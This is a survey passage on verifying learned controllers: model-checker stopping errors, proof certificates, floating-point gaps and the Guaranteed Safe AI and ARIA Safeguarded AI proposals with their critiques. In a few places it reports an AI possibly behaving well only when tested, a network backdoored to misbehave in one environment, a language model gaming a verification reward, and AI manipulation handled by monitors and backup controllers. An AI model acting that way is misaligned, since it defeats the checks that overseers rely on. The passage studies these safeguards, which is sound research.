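The gap is large even if all tiles are equally good. The calculation treats the tiles as independent, so if each of the 576 tiles fits with probability 0.78, they all fit with probability 0.78⁵⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁶². To reach 0.95 for the whole model, each tile would need a probability of about 0.9999. Peper and colleagues mention the minimum over tiles as a conservative alternative but prefer the median, because tiles with little data make the minimum very low. Even the minimum is not conservative enough, because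 the probability that all tiles fit can be lower than the smallest single value.

Requiring a fit in every tile is stricter than necessary, since a tile the system almost never enters has little effect on its success. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the tiles that most affect the verified probability, but have not yet done so. An analyst with enough new data could also use it to rebuild the intervals and run the checker again, which would give an ordinary PAC guarantee for the new environment.

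The original intervals have a similar problem. The printed algorithm divides the permitted error probability by the number of possible estimates, but apparently not by the number of tiles. At the 95% level, all the intervals for any one tile are then correct with probability at least 0.95, but the theorem requires that probability for all the intervals in the model together. In the mountain-car model, up to 50 of the 1,008 tiles could be expected to contain a wrong interval. Dividing by the number of tiles as well would repair the guarantee but, by Hoeffding's formula, would make the intervals about one and a half times as wide.

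The algorithm as printed also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once in a tile, but an estimate that has not occurred in 100 images could still have a probability of almost 0.06.

The method also assumes that the environment's random effects are independent from one step to the next. Errors that come in runs can have the same frequencies as independent ones, so a new environment could fit every interval and still be much more dangerous. The method does not measure how often whole sequences of errors occur, which would reveal the difference.

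### When the checker stops too early

The checker can return a wrong number even when the model is correct. Value iteration usually stops when a round changes the values by less than a set threshold, but the result can still be far from the true value.

For example, the crash probability of the robot with short steps satisfies x = 0.0004 + 0.99x, so its true value is 0.04. Value iteration starts from 0, and each round removes only 1% of the remaining error, so the error is always 99 times the latest change. With a threshold of 0.0001 on that change, it stops after 139 rounds and returns 0.030, so an analyst with a limit of 0.035 would wrongly accept the robot.

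A smaller threshold solves the problem for this robot, but no fixed threshold is safe for every model. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a 41-state MDP based on an example by Haddad and Monmege, who had pointed out the problem. The correct probability was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.194 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. The researchers also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

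According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, value iteration is still the default for MDPs, with a relative threshold of one in a million. Users can select interval iteration instead. It runs value iteration upward from 0 and downward from 1, and stops when the two results are close enough. The true value always lies between them. As in the guided search by Brázdil and colleagues, the checker may first have to merge groups of states that can lead to each other forever.

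*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another safe variant, which computes upper bounds as it runs. Optimistic value iteration guesses them instead. In an example from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019), the true value is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. Ordinary value iteration stops at 0.42. The optimistic method adds 0.05 to guess an upper bound of 0.47, then runs another round. The guess rises to 0.476, so the method rejects it and continues with a smaller threshold. The next guess, 0.524, falls to 0.519, and no other state's guess rises, which proves that the guess is an upper bound. The lower bound is then 0.479. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that ordinary value iteration is accurate enough in the vast majority of existing case studies, so the extra rounds usually just confirm its result.

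### Proofs and certificates for the checker's answer

A safe algorithm can still contain a programming error. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission, which affects one of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that in mcsta, an established checker, interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

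Rounding causes further errors, because computers store most numbers only approximately. Kohlen and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval between the bounds but not push the true value out of it. They proved their program correct with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers everything from the definition of an MDP to the low-level code, but not the software that reads the model and prepares it for the algorithm. On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, the program was about as fast as unverified versions.

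Another approach is to leave the checker unverified and test each of its answers. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, have Storm produce a certificate, a short proof that a separate program can check. For an upper bound, the certificate is a number for each state, and the program tests whether one step of the calculation increases any of these numbers. This test confirmed 0.045 for the slow robot.

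The reverse test alone does not prove a lower bound. If a state's only action leads back to the same state, its equation is x = x, which a value of 1 satisfies even though the system never reaches the target from there. The certificate therefore also gives each state a distance to the target, which proves that the target is reachable.

Chatterjee and colleagues obtained certified answers for 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Producing certificates with exact arithmetic typically took at most twice as long as an ordinary check. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding, and safer rounding produced fewer. Models with more than ten million states usually exceeded the time limit. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) presented an earlier method that did not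 include a verified checking program and could not handle states that lead to each other forever.

A certificate proves only that the answer is right for the MDP that Storm built. Storm may still have translated the PRISM file into that MDP incorrectly, and the file may not describe the real system accurately.

### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about neural networks. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which a trained network violated a property that a verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier return wrong results.

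More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that floating-point results depend on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware and software. For example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In standard double precision, working from left to right gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, while subtracting first gives 1. A network that brakes only if this sum is above 0.5 would brake on a machine that subtracts first but not on one that works from left to right. The paper describes how an attacker could use this effect to build a network that misbehaves only in a chosen environment. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not detect the misbehavior.

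A safety margin protects most ordinary networks from rounding errors. The robot's two-neuron controller moves fast when its output y is above 0, and the analyst proved that y is at least 0.5 throughout the region. Rounding errors in such a small network are many orders of magnitude below 0.5, so they cannot change the action. If the proved minimum were closer to 0 than the largest possible rounding error, the analyst could include both actions in the abstraction and have the checker use the worse one. This requires a bound on the rounding error for every order of operations the deployed software might use.

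Running the controller in every state avoids the gap if the analyst uses the same software and hardware as in operation and the outputs are repeatable. The recorded actions then include the effects of rounding.

### Computed probabilities and observed frequencies

Two perception studies report both a computed probability and how often the same event occurred in separate runs. A study of a traffic monitor allows an indirect comparison.

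| Study | Computed | Observed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaveland and colleagues, intervals with added margin | a range for each bin width | crash rate of 0.66 in 500 runs | every range contains the true rate |
| Cleaveland and colleagues, point estimates | a range for each bin width | the same runs | every range misses it |
| Peper and colleagues, original environment | success probability of 0.58 to 1 | success in all of 1,000 runs, four times | the range contains the true rate |
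| Peper and colleagues, shifted estimates | the same range | success rates of 0.025 to 0.505 | the range misses all ten |
| Wang and colleagues, traffic monitor | risk above 0.5 | a warning in 75% of safe runs | the monitor probably overstates the risk |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the choice of perception model matters, because the detector, simulator and crashes were the same in both. The failures under shifted estimates are less informative than they look, because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly outside the computed range.

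Agreement also means little if the range is wide. In the original environment, 1,000 successes in a row show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.005. The model's upper bound is 0.42, about 80 times as high. An analyst with these runs therefore learns more about this task from counting successes than from the model. The model remains useful for other starting points and requirements, which the runs did not test.

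The mismatch between the computed probability and the real system is clearest when the model's states were learned from data. For the consensus protocol that Tappler and colleagues studied, both learned models gave 0 instead of 0.107 because they lacked the relevant states. Interval iteration, exact arithmetic and a certificate would all have confirmed the 0. In the experiments described here, missing states and shifted environments caused much larger errors than rounding did.

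All the observed frequencies in the table come from simulators, so they don't show whether the simulators resemble real roads. They also concern failures frequent enough to be counted.

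## Proposals to rest AI safety on verified world models

The learned components in these experiments are mostly small controllers and perception networks. Some researchers want the same kind of guarantees for much more capable AI systems, including ones that could cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of such systems should have to show that the risk of harm is below an agreed limit, as safety-critical industries such as aviation already do.

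Proponents of verified world models do not think testing alone can show that an AI system is safe. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. In that case, more tests of the same kind would not improve the estimate of its failure rate in real use.

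### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, pairs an AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification, written for instance in PCTL, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The robot from the first section is a small example. Its table of probabilities is the world model, P≤0.05 [F crash] is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

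A specification for an advanced AI would be harder to write. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) gives an example specification that limits the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000, counting only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Checking it requires comparing two versions of each possible future, one where the AI acts and one where it does not. The AI could leave the total probability of harm unchanged and still violate the limit, by saving some people and injuring others. An ordinary PCTL formula describes the runs of a single system, so an analyst would have to build a joint model of both versions.

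### Which parts could be learned

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to establish what the network does. Another AI can search for the proof, as with supermartingale certificates, if a trusted program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

Learning the world model is riskier, because the verifier does not check the model itself. The paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models that an AI helps to write and experts audit in full rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still. A learner could also keep a probability distribution over many possible models, which would make its predictions less confident in unfamiliar situations,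 but calculating this distribution exactly is usually infeasible.

Parts of the specification could be learned too. For example, a formula might use a neural network to decide whether a scene contains an injured person. Some researchers try to infer the whole specification from human choices, but different goals can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. A slightly wrong specification can also fail badly when a capable AI optimises for it.

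### Why the world model needs ranges

Many facts about the world have no known probability, especially what a particular person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models that combine probabilities with sets of possibilities. For each person, the model would list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove that the requirement holds for every one. Interval MDPs are a simple version of this idea.

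Suppose a robot passes a person in a corridor. The person steps into its path with probability q, and the robot then fails to stop with probability 0.01. If the analyst guesses that q is 0.05, the calculated collision probability is 0.0005, but the guess may be wrong. If q can be anything from 0 to 0.2, the collision probability is at most 0.002. With no assumption about q, it is at most 0.01.

If the required limit is 0.01, the analyst does not need to model human behaviour. If it is 0.001, the analyst has to justify assuming that q is at most 0.1. Over 100 such encounters with independent braking failures, the bound without any assumption about q rises to 0.63.

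The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. To keep the total chance of a model error below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about one in ten million. Showing this from data alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million independent steps without an error.

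### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Under its 2024 plan, the most capable AI models would help experts write world models, train controllers that are easy to verify, and search for proofs. A "gatekeeper" would allow a controller to run only if a verified program accepted its proof. Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, with better performance and robustness than existing operations.

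By April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled its planned funding for machine-learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, again citing the speed of AI progress. It did not report that modelling physical systems had failed.

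Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, keeps imprecise probabilities and physical systems among its long-term aims, but the current projects are closer to conventional software verification. The programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

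Much of the research is still theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work by Abate on certifying AI agents, by Calinescu on modelling and verifying probabilistic systems, and by Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Capucci and Myers, also funded by ARIA, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for the parts of a larger system. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built models of their processes, and is now developing tools with companies. ARIA lists no physical system running under a verified probability bound, so the demonstration planned in 2024 has not yet happened.

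### World models that change during operation

In ARIA's original design, people audit the world model before the AI runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should also revise and recheck its model as it works. The agent would learn from rewards derived from a formal requirement, verify its policy during training, and keep measuring how far its model can be trusted. When the agent met something new, a language model would write a new world model.

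Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, although it has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. After 20 trips without a forklift, the chance of meeting one could still be as high as 14% per trip, at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 such trips, and the robot risks meeting a forklift on each one.

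If a corridor is blocked, the language model writes a PRISM program that describes the new situation, and Storm checks the program against the requirement. The language model uses any counterexamples to revise the program. The robot then acts on the result, gathers new observations and repeats the process.

Storm can detect that the robot would violate the requirement in the modelled warehouse, but not that the program left out the forklifts. Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. The language model could then earn rewards by describing an unrealistically safe warehouse, unless the reward also depended on how well the program predicts later observations.

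The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error are conservative, and that methods that guarantee each new policy is no worse than the last need a lot of data. The closest tested component is the 2021 latent model, whose bisimulation bounds were too loose to be informative.

### The case against formal guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof covers a system of symbols, not the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis Dickson cites, software causes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

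Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a requested DNA sequence is unlikely to be harmful. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

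Some requirements may have no adequate formal statement. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification against misinformation from a chatbot would have to cover how each reader interprets and uses its answers.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof.

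### Narrow domains, conservative bounds and fallback controllers

Dickson says the proponents hope to prove failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, who now works for ARIA, replies that the proposal allows specifications with a nonzero probability of harm. Ammann answers other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and accepts some of the limits. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

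Ammann argues that within suitable domains, a model can be accurate without being precise. An analyst could rule out infection by a virus by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. Because this check is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only viral entry, so it would miss another harm Dickson mentions, which is DNA that someone inserts into human cells with gene-editing tools.

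A backup controller can make the world model much simpler. Suppose an unverified network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and a simple backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 40 metres to stop. Once a second, a monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the car after one more second under the network's control. If the car is 70 metres from an obstacle, 50 metres would remain after that second, so the network keeps control. At 50 metres, only 30 would remain, so the backup takes over immediately and stops the car 10 metres from the obstacle.

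The monitor checks only one second ahead, and nobody has to analyse the network. The proof depends on the braking figure and the measured distance. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. If the distance comes from a camera network, the proof also depends on that network's accuracy. The design also requires a safe state to return to, but an AI agent cannot undo a leak once it has sent out a confidential file.

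Ammann also recommends a run-time monitor that compares observations with the world model and hands over control to the backup if they disagree. A critic commenting on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor tests. Whether the monitor can react in time is a harder question, since some warnings in Wang and colleagues' traffic tests came less than a second before the violation.

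Another commenter asks how anyone could soundly model human psychology, since the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. Ammann's post suggests restricting what such an AI can communicate. If a task has a provably unique correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. Few tasks outside mathematics and engineering are likely to have such an answer.

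### How far published experiments have got

Published experiments involve far smaller systems than these proposals do. Sound bounds for neural controllers in continuous environments covered at most four state variables and fewer than 200 hidden neurons, while Hatfield-Dodds describes a language model with a few billion weights as very small. A fallback controller avoids this problem because its proof does not involve the network's weights.

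It is harder to get useful bounds from conservative world models. Cleaveland and colleagues, and Peper and colleagues, computed ranges that contained the true rates in unchanged conditions, though some were very wide. Each test involved a single vehicle or agent with a simple task. Conservative bounds can therefore work in small, well-measured settings, but no experiment described here shows that they remain useful for an electricity grid or a supply chain.

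Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). This supports the proponents' expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. It does not answer Dickson's main objection. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling the physical world. Ammann likewise expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.
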